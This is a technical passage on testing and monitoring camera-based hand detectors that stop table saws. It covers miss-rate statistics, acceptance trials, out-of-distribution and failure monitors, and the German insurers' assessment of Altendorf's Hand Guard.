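Generated images are most useful for deciding what to photograph next. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested nine vehicle detectors on 5,453 generated aerial images. All nine were weak on city scenes, and seven were weak on industrial scenes. The team then added about 2,000 real images of each of these scene types to the training data, and eight of the nine detectors improved, by up to 13 percentage points.

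These gains were measured on generated test images, so we can't tell from them how much the detectors improved on real ones. People also had to check the labels, because they approved only 58.5% of the boxes that other models drew on the generated images.

A probe can greatly exaggerate a loss. At the saw, the loss on painted hands was 3.7 times the loss on real gloves. A probe can also understate a loss. The fall with motion blur was only 0.01, which is reassuring if the painted blur looks like a fast hand but meaningless if the generator barely blurred the image.

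A tester should therefore confirm every result with real photographs before anyone relies on it. Many conditions are easy to stage with the blade off, for example by sprinkling sawdust on the table, switching off half the lamps or waving a hand quickly. The tester starts with the conditions where the probe shows a large loss, but every listed condition eventually needs a real test, even if the probe shows no loss. Painted images never count towards the number of trials in an acceptance test.

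### How many trials a miss rate requires

Suppose the detector finds every hand in a test of n trials. Its true miss rate p may still be above zero, because a detector that seldom misses can get through a short test by luck. If the trials are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

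If a detector misses no hands in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a bound of 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without a miss for each condition. If the detector misses any hands, reaching the same bound takes more trials.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss | Trials with two misses |
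|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 6,300 |

At 20 seconds per trial, 3,000 trials take nearly 17 hours. No plant can do this for thousands of combinations of gloves, boards and lamps, so each plant has to decide which conditions need a bound of 0.1% and which need only 1%.

A detector also has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. With a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A supplier who fails may be tempted to keep submitting new versions until one passes. If five versions all have a true miss rate of 0.1%, each has a 5% chance of passing its own set of 3,000 trials, and the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The buyer should therefore set the number of attempts before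 testing begins.

### Why 3,000 frames are not 3,000 trials

A camera recording twelve images a second captures 3,000 frames in just over four minutes. If they all show the same hand in the same glove, the detector may find it in every frame simply because that hand is easy to detect.

A common formula estimates how many independent trials such data are worth:

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

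Here n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per recording, and ρ measures how similar the results within a recording are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. Suppose there are 30 recordings of 100 frames each and ρ is 0.9. The 3,000 frames then count as 3,000/90.1, or about 33, independent trials. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 9%, compared with 0.1% if all 3,000 frames were treated as independent.

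Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether car detectors that use laser-scanner data still met a limit on wrong detections after a change of distance, weather or dataset. Some changes clearly broke the limit when each frame counted as a trial. But neither of the two well-known driving datasets was large enough to show that any of their limits was met when each continuous recording counted as one trial.

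At the saw, one trial should be one approach of a hand towards the blade, with the motor off. Between trials, the worker takes the hand off the table and changes the pose, the position or the board. The tester also has to define a miss for the whole approach. For instance, an approach could count as a miss if the controller sends no stop signal before the fingertips reach the danger zone. This definition catches errors that single-frame recall can overlook, such as a bounding box that appears too late or leaves out the fingers.

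Even separate approaches aren't fully independent if the same person makes all of them. The detector may perform worse with one person's skin tone or way of holding a board, and more approaches by other people would hardly reveal it. The tester should spread the trials over as many people, pairs of gloves and days as practical.

### A specimen acceptance table

The following results are invented. Twenty people who do not appear in the training images made the approaches over two weeks. The detector ran at the threshold it will use in production. The buyer set a limit of 0.1% for every listed condition.

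| Condition | Approaches | Missed | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | Pass |
| Yellow glove A | 3,000 | 0 | 0.10% | Pass |
| Grey glove B | 3,000 | 2 | 0.21% | Fail |
| Lowest listed light, all listed hands | 1,200 | 0 | 0.25% | Fail, too few trials |
| Green glove, unlisted and never used in development | 300 | 41 | 17% | For information |

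The detector missed 2 of 10,200 approaches across the four listed conditions, which puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 0.06%. A buyer who looked only at this total would accept the detector.

The supplier has to show that the miss rate with glove B is below 0.1%. This test doesn't show that, although the two misses don't prove that the rate is above 0.1% either. Patel and Jung distinguish between limits that the data show are met, limits that the data show are broken, and limits that remain undetermined. For acceptance, an undetermined result has to count as a fail, or a supplier could pass by testing less. The low-light test can continue to its planned 3,000 approaches. The detector has to be repaired and go through new trials with glove B, or glove B has to come off the list.

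The green glove result doesn't count towards acceptance because nobody promised that the detector would work with that glove. The detector missed about one approach in seven in this test, so the plant knows what to expect when somebody wears an unapproved pair.

The buyer should also fail the system in these cases, whatever the table says:

- The saw stops too often without a hand near the blade, for example more than 10 times in 1,000 boards. Without this limit, a supplier could pass just by lowering the threshold.
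- The misses cluster on one person, one board or one part of the table, even if their number is within the limit.
- Somebody removed a miss from the count afterwards because the pose or the glove was "unusual", although the operating conditions list includes it.
- The supplier changed the model, the threshold or the camera after the test.

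## Detecting unfamiliar images while the line runs

A plant can't measure recall directly while the line is running, but it can add a monitor, which is a program or sensor that checks for signs that the detector may be failing.

### A missed hand leaves no box to check

Confidence is easiest to check when a model always gives an answer, as a defect classifier does when it labels and scores every part. A hand detector outputs only the boxes that pass its threshold, so if it misses a gloved hand, there may be no box and no score to check. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude that confidence alone is not enough to find missed objects.

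In *Monitoring RAS operation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues give guidance for a robot cell whose camera records 30 images a second. They discard any result with a confidence below 80%. They accept that the model may miss a person in one image and rely on the following images to detect them. This works when a brief blur causes the miss, but not when a glove causes a long run of misses. They warn against relying on their method as the only safety system.

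A monitor for missed hands therefore has to examine the whole image, separate regions of it, or a signal that does not come from the detector. Whole-image checks are less sensitive to small changes. The camera guarding one saw covers an area of 1,558 by 1,262 mm, and a hand of 200 by 100 mm fills about 1% of it. If the software averages its features over the image, a new glove shifts the average by roughly 1% of the change on the hand. Replacing a dark board with a white one shifts the average far more, so the monitor may flag the board and miss the glove.

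Checking each region separately avoids this but creates more chances for a false alarm. On a 16 by 16 grid, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per region means about 2.5% of images contain at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9999²⁵⁶), assuming the regions are independent.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score measures how unlike the training images a new image is, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability. A classifier calculates a raw value f_k, called a logit, for each class k and converts the logits into probabilities:

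p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)).

The score is the largest of these probabilities, and a low value triggers the alarm. This method needs a threshold but no extra training. On three image collections, a correctly classified image had a higher score than a wrongly classified one in 87% to 97% of comparisons. But the values themselves can mislead. A classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%. The score is still a common baseline, and *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses it as one of three for finding new kinds of fault.

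Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, calculate an energy score directly from the logits:

E = −T × log(e^(f_1/T) + … + e^(f_K/T)).

T is a constant, set to 1 here. Familiar images tend to have lower energy E, so the monitor flags an image when −E is too small. In an invented example, an inspection classifier gives a familiar part logits of 11 and 5 and an unfamiliar part logits of 7 and 1. Softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the largest probability is 0.998 for both parts. However, −E is 11.0 for the familiar part and 7.0 for the unfamiliar one.

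Liu and colleagues tested a classifier on six collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The energy score wrongly accepted 33% of the unfamiliar images on average, compared with 51% for the softmax score.

Neither score helps much with a detector that has "hand" as its only class. At each place in the image, such a detector calculates one number, z, which is equivalent to logits of z for "hand" and 0 for "background". The table gives both scores for the earlier invented glove example and for a place in the image that shows only the empty table.

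| Place in the image | z | Hand score | Maximum probability | −E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| Yellow glove | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Blue glove | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Blue glove on a blue-grey surface | −1.8 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Empty table | −4.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The maximum probability is lowest for the yellow glove, which the detector finds at a threshold of 0.5. It is higher for the blue glove and higher still where the glove blends into the surface, because the detector then assigns background a higher probability. The energy score follows the hand score, so any threshold that flags the blue glove also flags the empty table.

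Other scores use the features that the network calculates before it decides. For the Mahalanobis distance, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, credit to Lee and colleagues (2018), the developer calculates the mean μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. The distance of a new feature vector f is

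d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

If there are several classes, each has its own mean, and the method uses the smallest distance. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.1 in training. Changing the first by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, while the same change in the second gives 5. A blue glove could therefore stand out if some feature responds to blue and hardly varied in training. The method assumes that features follow a bell-shaped distribution, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) explains, but real features may not.

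The nearest-neighbour distance needs no such assumption. The developer stores the training features, and the monitor measures the distance from a new image to the k-th closest stored one:

d_k = ‖f − f_(k)‖.

Anomaly detectors for parts use much the same calculation. Zimmermann and colleagues used the distance to the fifth-closest image, and Yatbaz and colleagues averaged the squared distances to the 50 closest frames in which the detector had missed nothing.

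Both distances depend on what the features represent. A detector trained on bare hands may have learned to treat everything without skin as background. Its features for a blue glove could then resemble those for an empty table, and both distances would stay small. Features from a general-purpose image model may better distinguish the glove from the table, but they also change when new boards or tools appear.

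An ensemble needs several trained models and enough computing power to run them all. The monitor can measure their disagreement as

D = H(p̄) − (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M,

where p₁ to p_M are the members' probabilities for "hand", p̄ is their average, and H is the entropy, the measure of uncertainty introduced with the glove tests. Members at 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 give D = 0.28. Four members at 0.5 give zero, because they are all uncertain but agree. Four members at 0.02 also give zero.

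The monitor can also compare boxes and flag any place where one member detects a hand and the others don't. This reveals a missing box unless all the members miss the glove.

There appears to be no published trial of these scores on a change of glove colour alone, so their response to a blue glove must be inferred from the formulas.

### Novelty and failure

All these scores are useful only if the vision model tends to fail on unfamiliar images and work on familiar ones. Guérin and colleagues tested this assumption by simulating a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of classifier. Even when the unfamiliar images showed entirely new kinds of objects, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It missed more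 when only the conditions had changed, as with blur or altered brightness.

In one of their examples, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of the same images at twice the brightness. If a line produced 1,000 images of each kind, the classifier would make 63 errors on the ordinary images and 196 on the bright ones. A perfect novelty detector would flag all the bright images and none of the ordinary ones. It would catch 196 of the 259 errors (76%), but 804 of its 1,000 alarms would be for images the classifier got right.

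At a saw, likewise, the hand detector may easily find an unfamiliar pink glove that stands out against the wood, yet miss an ordinary bare hand half hidden by a board. A novelty detector would stop the saw for the glove but not for the bare hand.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, tested filters for unfamiliar input in a system that predicts a worker's movements from camera images so that a robot can stop in time. The image filter separated the system's own images from a dataset of tigers with an AUROC of 0.9976. A similar filter for movements reached 0.9858 against movements in scrambled order. But filtering removed only 2 of the 436 cases in which a joint lay outside its predicted zone. In these cases the system misjudged a joint's position rather than missing a person, so the figure does not transfer directly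 to a hand detector. Still, it shows that a near-perfect score against tigers is little evidence that a monitor will catch the system's own mistakes.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a monitor on the detector's failures instead. They ran YOLOv8 on labelled photographs and marked each one unsafe if the detector had missed anybody. Their monitor, KGFP, converts YOLOv8's internal features and those of DINO, a general image model, into two lists of 64 numbers and measures the angle between them. It learns to make the angle small for safe photographs and large for unsafe ones.

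On familiar photographs, KGFP separated safe cases from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.929. Three novelty scores adapted to the same detector reached only 0.525 to 0.543, hardly better than chance. On six kinds of shifted image, including drawings, tattoos and bad weather, KGFP reached 0.803 and the novelty scores 0.524 to 0.689. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gives KGFP an advantage, because it was trained on examples of misses and the novelty scores were not.

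When KGFP's threshold was set to reject 5% of safe familiar photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the familiar photographs that KGFP accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the familiar photographs. On the shifted images, the same threshold raised the figure only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion also gives 85% for new kinds of image, but its results table contradicts this. A failure predictor can work well on the kinds of miss it has learned and still overlook most misses of another kind. A plant that trains one on missed bare hands can't assume it will also catch missed gloves.

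*Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) reports that combining novelty and failure checks gave better results than using either alone in two simulated robot-assembly tasks. The method in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) first sets a limit on acceptable error, then uses a novelty score to predict when the system will exceed it. At a saw, this would mean choosing the score's threshold using approaches to the saw that the detector is known to have missed.

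### 43,200 false alarms in a shift

A false-alarm rate of 5% is common in research papers. At 30 frames a second, an eight-hour shift contains

30 × 3,600 × 8 = 864,000 frames.

Even if the detector works perfectly all day, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 43,200 false alarms, or 90 a minute. The rate would have to be about 0.0001% to average one false alarm per shift.

Most alarms would also be false when the detector misses some hands. Suppose the detector misses a hand in 0.1% of frames, and the monitor flags 80% of those frames and 5% of the rest. The monitor then flags about 690 frames with a miss and 43,160 without one, so fewer than 2% of its alarms correspond to a miss.

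Requiring several flagged frames in a row would reduce false alarms. If frames were independent, three false flags in a row would occur about 108 times a shift (0.05³ × 864,000) and five in a row about once every four shifts. But the fifth frame comes 0.13 seconds after the first, and in that time a hand moving at 2 m/s travels 27 cm. Requiring consecutive flags also means missing more real failures. If the monitor flags 80% of the frames with a missed hand, it flags any particular five in a row only 33% of the time.

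Neighbouring frames are not independent, however. A reflection that lasts ten seconds can cause 300 flags in a row. If all 43,200 false flags came in runs of that length, there would be 144 runs, and the five-frame rule would raise a false alarm for each one.

The results of Thumm and colleagues show how strongly flags can cluster. Their system normally needs 50 valid images in a row to make a prediction, and they calculate that flagging 5% of images at random would invalidate 92.3% of its predictions. In their test, at least one of the last three images had a flag at 12.6% of time steps, so the filter flagged at least 4.2% of images. If those flags had been independent, about 88% of 50-image windows would have contained one, but only 16.6% did. Because flags can cluster this way, a plant can't calculate its false alarms from the rate per frame and has to count them on recordings of whole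 shifts.

The measured gains from pooling are also small. Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor, TRIM, that summarises a car detector's internal features and compares the summaries from four frames, half a second apart. Using four frames instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the frames in which the detector missed an object, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.818 to 0.759. Using eight frames gave about the same AUROC as using two.

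The monitor's processing time adds to the delay. Thumm and colleagues' image filter took 36 ms on a powerful graphics card, almost three times as long as the model it checked. A camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 33 ms, so this filter could not keep up.

A plant can use two alarm levels. The alarm that stops the blade has to be fast and very rarely false, so its threshold must be strict. A more sensitive alarm can save images for review at the end of the shift, where a delay of several hours matters less. At the saw, an unfamiliar image has to count as a possible hand. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) lists suppressing the model's output on unfamiliar inputs as a common measure, but here that would delete any boxes the detector had drawn, and the controller would receive the same empty list as when nobody is there.

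### Comparing one shift with another

Some changes are too slow to make any single frame look strange. A drift test compares all the frames of a shift with a reference set recorded when the system was known to work. For one measured value, such as brightness, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = max |F_ref(x) − F_shift(x)|.

F(x) is the share of frames with a value of x or less. D is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap.

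In an invented example, the reference frames have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 15. The averages for normal work shifts vary less, with a standard deviation of 2. An ageing lamp lowers the brightness by half a unit a week, so after twelve weeks the average is 114. That is ordinary for a single frame but three standard deviations below normal for a whole work shift. If brightness follows a bell curve, D is about 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for an ordinary work shift whose average is 2 units off.

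If one worker uses the saw for 20 minutes in new gloves, his 36,000 frames make up 4.2% of the shift. D therefore can't rise by more than 0.042, even if the measured value changes completely in every one of those frames, and a rise that small is within the normal variation between shifts. The result also comes after he has finished work. Testing ten-minute blocks would make the glove frames a larger share of each test, but it would give 48 results a shift, and many of them would reflect a change of board.

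The usual significance limits are also unsuitable here because they would trigger an alarm on almost every shift. For two sets of 864,000 independent frames, a D of only 0.002 would count as significant. The plant should record several weeks of normal shifts that include the usual range of boards or part variants, calculate D for each shift, and set the limit above the values that normally occur.

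A drift alarm does not show whether recall has fallen. Hodge and colleagues advise deciding in advance what to do immediately after an alert, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause. If a lamp is the suspected cause, somebody could measure the light on the table, test the system with the known hands or parts described below, and replace the lamp if necessary.

### Reference parts and dummy hands

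An operator can test the inspection system directly at the start of a shift by running a few good parts and a few with known defects through it and checking that it sorts them correctly. This can reveal a dirty lens, a failed lamp or a threshold that somebody raised and forgot to lower. The check needs real parts because stored photographs would test the software but not the lamp or the lens.

A short check reliably detects only large drops in recall. If the system's recall for a scratch has dropped to 50%, the chance that it catches ten scratched parts in a row is about 0.1%. If recall has dropped only to 95%, the chance is about 60%. The system should therefore record each part's score as well as the verdict, so that operators can see a scratch's score drifting towards the threshold before the system misses it.

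The longer the interval between checks, the more parts are in doubt after a failure. At 300 parts an hour, a check once per eight-hour shift leaves up to 2,400 parts to inspect again, while an hourly check leaves up to 300. Reference parts also wear, because handling can polish a fine scratch or fill it with dirt. The plant should keep a second set in a drawer and compare the two sets regularly.

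At a saw with the blade off, the operator can fit a dummy hand with each glove from the operating conditions list and place it in marked positions. During the acceptance test, the tester should check that the detector gives the dummy about the same scores as a real hand in the same glove. A start-up check that looks for the operator's own hands has the advantage of testing the detector on the gloves he is actually wearing.

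A known-input check cannot cover a glove that nobody puts under the camera. Novelty scores need no example of the new glove, but they may not change when it appears, so the two methods complement each other.

### Comparing the camera with an independent signal

An independent signal can reveal a miss that doesn't show up in the detector's own data. For example, the motor current shows when the saw is cutting. If the operator feeds boards by hand, the software can flag any cut in which the detector never finds a hand. Forty such cuts in a row would strongly suggest gloves that the detector can't recognise. The rule fails if the operator's hands are outside the image or he uses a long push stick, and the flag comes too late to prevent an injury during the first cut.

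Thumm and colleagues use a related rule. They assume that one person is always present, so their system treats an image without a person as out-of-distribution. When it uses a depth camera, the system also rejects any pose whose depth differs from the median by more than 0.8 m.

A second sensor can even give an estimate of recall on the running line:

camera recall ≈ approaches that both sensors register / approaches that the second sensor registers.

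Suppose a depth sensor registers 1,000 hand approaches in a week and the camera detects 970 of them, an estimated recall of 0.97. If the estimate falls to 0.70 the week after new gloves arrive, the plant has good evidence of a problem without labelling any images.

The estimate is reliable only if the sensors miss hands for different reasons. A hand under the workpiece is hidden from both sensors, so neither number includes it and the estimate comes out too high. If the depth sensor mistakes offcuts for hands, the estimate comes out too low. Someone should therefore review a sample of the images in which only one sensor detects a hand. Yatbaz and colleagues point out that in cars, extra sensors used only for monitoring are not always worth their cost. At a single saw, a plant might install one for the first few weeks and again whenever the gloves change.

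### Choosing a monitor by the misses it flags

A buyer needs to know what share of the detector's misses the monitor flags at a rate of false alarms that the plant can tolerate. AUROC does not give this figure. Yatbaz and colleagues report the trade-off for the best version of TRIM:

| Frames with a miss that TRIM flags | False alarms among frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
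| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

TRIM raises a false alarm on almost a quarter of the frames without a miss, even when it is set to catch only half of the frames with one. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to other evidence. TRIM works on laser-scanner data from roads. A monitor for a fixed camera above a saw might do better, but the supplier would have to show that.

At the saw, the tester should count approaches instead of frames, and count a missed approach as flagged only if the monitor's alarm comes in time to stop the blade. In the following invented test, the detector missed 100 approaches. The tester had set each monitor to give two false alarms a shift on recordings of normal work.

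| Monitor | Flagged of 60 misses with unlisted gloves | Flagged of 40 misses with half-hidden bare hands | Share of all misses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty score | 45 | 3 | 48% |
| Failure predictor | 30 | 26 | 56% |

If the test had included only gloves, the novelty score would have done better than the other monitor. The plant could run both monitors and stop the saw when either raises an alarm. This could double the false alarms, so the plant would have to make both thresholds stricter and repeat the test.

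A detector that misses one approach in 1,000 would need about 100,000 approaches to produce 100 misses. The tester can collect them much faster by deliberately testing with unlisted gloves, hidden hands and poor light, as long as none of these recordings were used to train the monitor. Even with 100 misses, the difference between 48% and 56% could be due to chance.

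## Deciding how much protection may depend on the camera

Even a well-tested detector with a good monitor will miss some hands, so a plant has to decide what else protects the operator when that happens. The German accident insurers worked through this question for the Hand Guard, a camera system that Altendorf sells on one of its dimension saws.

### How IFA assessed the Hand Guard

Standards require a dimension saw to have a blade guard, a hood that shields the operator from the part of the blade above the workpiece and from chips and dust. According to IFA, people often adjust the guard incorrectly and injuries still occur. BGHM counted 177 accidents on table saws in trade and industry between 2014 and 2017, or about 44 a year. Altendorf's managing director cites a much higher figure for circular saws, 120 a month, so the two figures probably cover different saws or injuries.

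In 2019, BGHM asked IFA to evaluate Altendorf's idea for an additional safeguard. When the camera software detects a hand approaching the danger zone, the machine drops the blade below the table. BGHM and IFA wrote the requirements for such a system. IFA checked them by first examining the specification and then carrying out a type examination, which included the function tests described earlier. The system passed both.

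IFA nevertheless classed the Hand Guard as an assistance system, which helps the operator but, unlike a protective device, does not count towards a machine's required risk reduction. Classing it as a protective device would require proof that it recognises all hands in every work situation, which IFA considers impossible for a system based on machine learning. Nobody can list every work situation, and even 3,000 trials without a miss only show that the miss rate under the tested condition is below about 0.1%.

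Conventional sensors can fail too, but engineers can state in advance what such sensors detect. A light barrier responds to any opaque object wide enough to interrupt a beam, so glove colour makes no difference.

The saw must therefore keep its blade guard. BGHM certified the saw and the Hand Guard together as one machine, and IFA says the system would need adapting for any other application. BG BAU says the certificate covers the reliability of hand detection. A buyer could mistake this for proof that the system finds every hand.

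### When the same camera becomes a protective device

DGUV Test, the insurers' testing organisation, has since set out the distinction in *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026), also known as GS-BAU-70. The current edition, valid since February 2026, defines five classes.

| Class | What the system does | Part of the risk reduction? | Example |
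|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs | No | Night-vision display |
| B | Warns | No | Warning that a person is nearby |
| C | Intervenes, but the user can override it | No | Hand detection on saws |
| D | Intervenes and may take over part of the task | Yes | A class C function that the risk reduction relies on |
| E | Works fully automatically | Outside the test principle | Driverless loading |

The same camera and software can belong to class C on one saw and class D on another. If a manufacturer removes the blade guard and relies on the camera to stop the blade, the camera becomes part of the risk reduction. It then has to meet every requirement for functional safety, which means working safely even when components fail.

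A class C system must automatically detect and report failures that the user would not notice. This requirement covers a dead camera but probably not a missed glove, which triggers no error. The testers may also measure detection rates, but only under the conditions they specify. A class C certificate is therefore no evidence that the system will detect an unlisted glove.

### What the start-up check catches

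The Hand Guard has to detect both of the operator's hands before the blade can turn, so its start-up check covers that day's gloves, lamp and lens dirt, even if nobody has listed the gloves.

| Situation | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|
| The operator arrives in gloves that the detector cannot find | Yes, the blade stays off |
| Somebody has covered the camera | Yes, at the next start |
| The operator changes gloves while the saw is running | Not before the next start |
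| Dust builds up during the shift | Not before the next start |
| White gloves stand out on the table but not on the next white board | No |
| The detector finds flat hands but misses hands gripping a board at an angle | No |
| A second person comes to help | Only if he tests his own hands |

IFA advises a second person to carry out that test by hand before starting work. The system can track more than two hands, but the start-up check doesn't require it to detect the helper's hands.

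How much the check reveals also depends on how many images it uses, which IFA does not specify. Suppose the detector finds each gloved hand in only 60% of images. If the results are independent, it finds both hands in 36% of images. It would then pass a check that requires both hands in only one of ten images 99% of the time (1 − 0.64¹⁰), but would almost never pass one that requires both hands in all ten (0.36¹⁰ is about 0.004%).

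Real images are not independent, and if the saw rejects an operator's hands, the operator will probably move them around until it accepts them. A buyer should ask how many successful images the check needs and try to pass it wearing gloves that the detector handles badly. The plant can make the check more useful by requiring a restart after every glove change and every break, with the operator's hands on the next board to be cut.

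### How far the hand travels before the blade is down

BG BAU's requirements sheet says that the blade drops within 50 to 210 milliseconds. At the maximum hand speed of 2 m/s, the hand travels between

2 m/s × 0.05 s = 0.10 m and 2 m/s × 0.21 s = 0.42 m

while the blade drops. BG BAU doesn't explain the range, though a blade that projects further above the table presumably takes longer to disappear.

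It is also unclear from the sheet whether these times include image processing. If they don't, the camera's delay has to be added. The table includes an assumed 100 milliseconds for taking the image, finding the hand and sending the stop signal.

| Time for the blade to drop | Hand travel during the drop | Hand travel including 100 ms of processing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 210 ms | 42 cm | 62 cm |
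| 250 ms (maximum in Altendorf's brochure) | 50 cm | 70 cm |

The monitored area measures 1,558 by 1,262 mm. If the blade were a point in the middle, the nearest edge would be 63 cm away, which is just enough for the 62 cm needed in the second row but too little for the 70 cm in the third. A real blade takes up space, so the distance from its edge is shorter. At 30 images a second, each image in which the detector misses the hand adds 6.7 cm to the distance needed, so three misses in a row add 20 cm.

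The saw can't stop whenever a hand comes within 62 cm, because operators normally work much closer to the blade. The controller presumably has to use the hand's speed and direction as well. A hand that feeds a board at 0.2 m/s travels only 6 cm in the same 310 milliseconds. But measuring speed requires at least two detections, so if the detector finds a glove only intermittently, the speed estimate is also late or wrong.

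A buyer should ask for the total time, measured with each listed glove, from when the hand enters the monitored area until the blade is below the table.

### What performance level c covers

BG BAU states that the Hand Guard's control meets performance level c (PL c). The standard ISO 13849-1 defines five levels, from a to e, for the parts of a control system that perform safety functions. At PL c, the expected rate of dangerous failures is below three per million hours. These failures include a broken wire or stuck valve that keeps the blade up after the controller signals it to drop.

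A detector can miss a blue glove when none of its parts is broken, and PL c does not limit such misses. Suppose hands approach the blade 100 times an hour and the detector misses one approach in 1,000. It then misses 0.1 approaches an hour, more than 30,000 times the PL c limit for dangerous hardware failures.

Duplicating the equipment does not solve this either. DGUV Test's *Allgemeine Grundsätze für die sicherheitstechnische Bewertung von Künstlicher Intelligenz (KI)* (2021), a set of general principles for assessing the safety of AI, explains that a safety function often has two channels, so that if one fails, the other still protects the operator and the machine goes into a safe state. The Hand Guard has two camera systems, which should help if one breaks down, but if both use detectors trained on the same images, both may miss the same glove.

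Kurzidem and colleagues tried to apply a performance level to a detector's misses. Their system has to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. On a deliberately difficult test set, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. Their target was PL b, with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. They calculated how many consecutive images would all have to miss the person:

0.2518ⁿ < 10⁻⁵, so n ≥ 9.

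They acknowledge that this works only if the misses are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses, but they found several. The calculation also has mismatched units, because the left side is the probability of missing a person in one group of nine images and the right side is a rate per hour. At 30 images a second, an hour contains 12,000 such groups. If somebody stayed in view throughout, the system would still miss them in about 0.05 groups an hour, nearly 5,000 times the limit. Not every miss would cause an accident, but combining nine images does not show that the system reaches PL b.

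Field experience can't easily fill the gap. BG BAU considers the Hand Guard's effectiveness and reliability proven by a 15-month trial on 50 saws. If each saw ran for 1,500 hours, the trial covered 75,000 machine-hours. Even with no misses, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate would be 3/75,000, or 40 per million hours, about 13 times the PL c limit. Most misses would also have gone unnoticed, because a miss causes no injury if the operator pulls his hand back in time.

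### Responding to a suspect image

If a monitor flags an unfamiliar image, the machine needs a predetermined response. DGUV Test's 2021 principles allow a reduced mode with substitute protection, another state defined in advance, or a shutdown. For factory cameras, this leaves four main options.

| Response | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Protects the operator even if the detector has missed his hand | Lost time and possibly a spoiled cut |
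| Slow down | Gives a robot more time and reduces the force of a collision | Longer cycle time; little use at a saw |
| Alert | Lets somebody clean a lens or change gloves | Too slow for a hand already close to the blade |
| Hand over to another sensor | Keeps the machine running | Price of the sensor and its own errors |

Stopping is the safest response at the saw, and on the Hand Guard it causes relatively little disruption. The blade drops without damaging the machine or workpiece, and BG BAU says the saw is ready again within 20 seconds. If one board in 100 causes a false stop and the plant cuts 400 boards in a shift, the resets take up to 80 seconds in total, probably less than the time spent realigning the boards.

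Slowing the blade would achieve little, since a blade at half speed still cuts fingers. Slowing a robot makes more sense, but the benefit is limited. Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, and the robot needs half a second to stop. They need to be at least (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 m apart when the robot begins to stop. Slowing the robot to 0.25 m/s reduces this only to 0.93 m, because the person's movement accounts for most of the distance.

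An alert depends on the operator's reaction. If he takes a second to react, a hand moving at 2 m/s travels two metres in that time. Alerts are suitable for slow changes, such as an ageing lamp, and for checks before the blade starts.

Handing over to a second sensor works only if that sensor doesn't share the camera's weakness. Kurzidem and colleagues added conventional motion detection, which can register a moving person whom the detector misses because of an unusual pose or a fire-protection suit. But it may miss someone standing still, and it reacts to driverless vehicles that the robot is supposed to ignore. At a saw, moving boards and dust could also trigger it.

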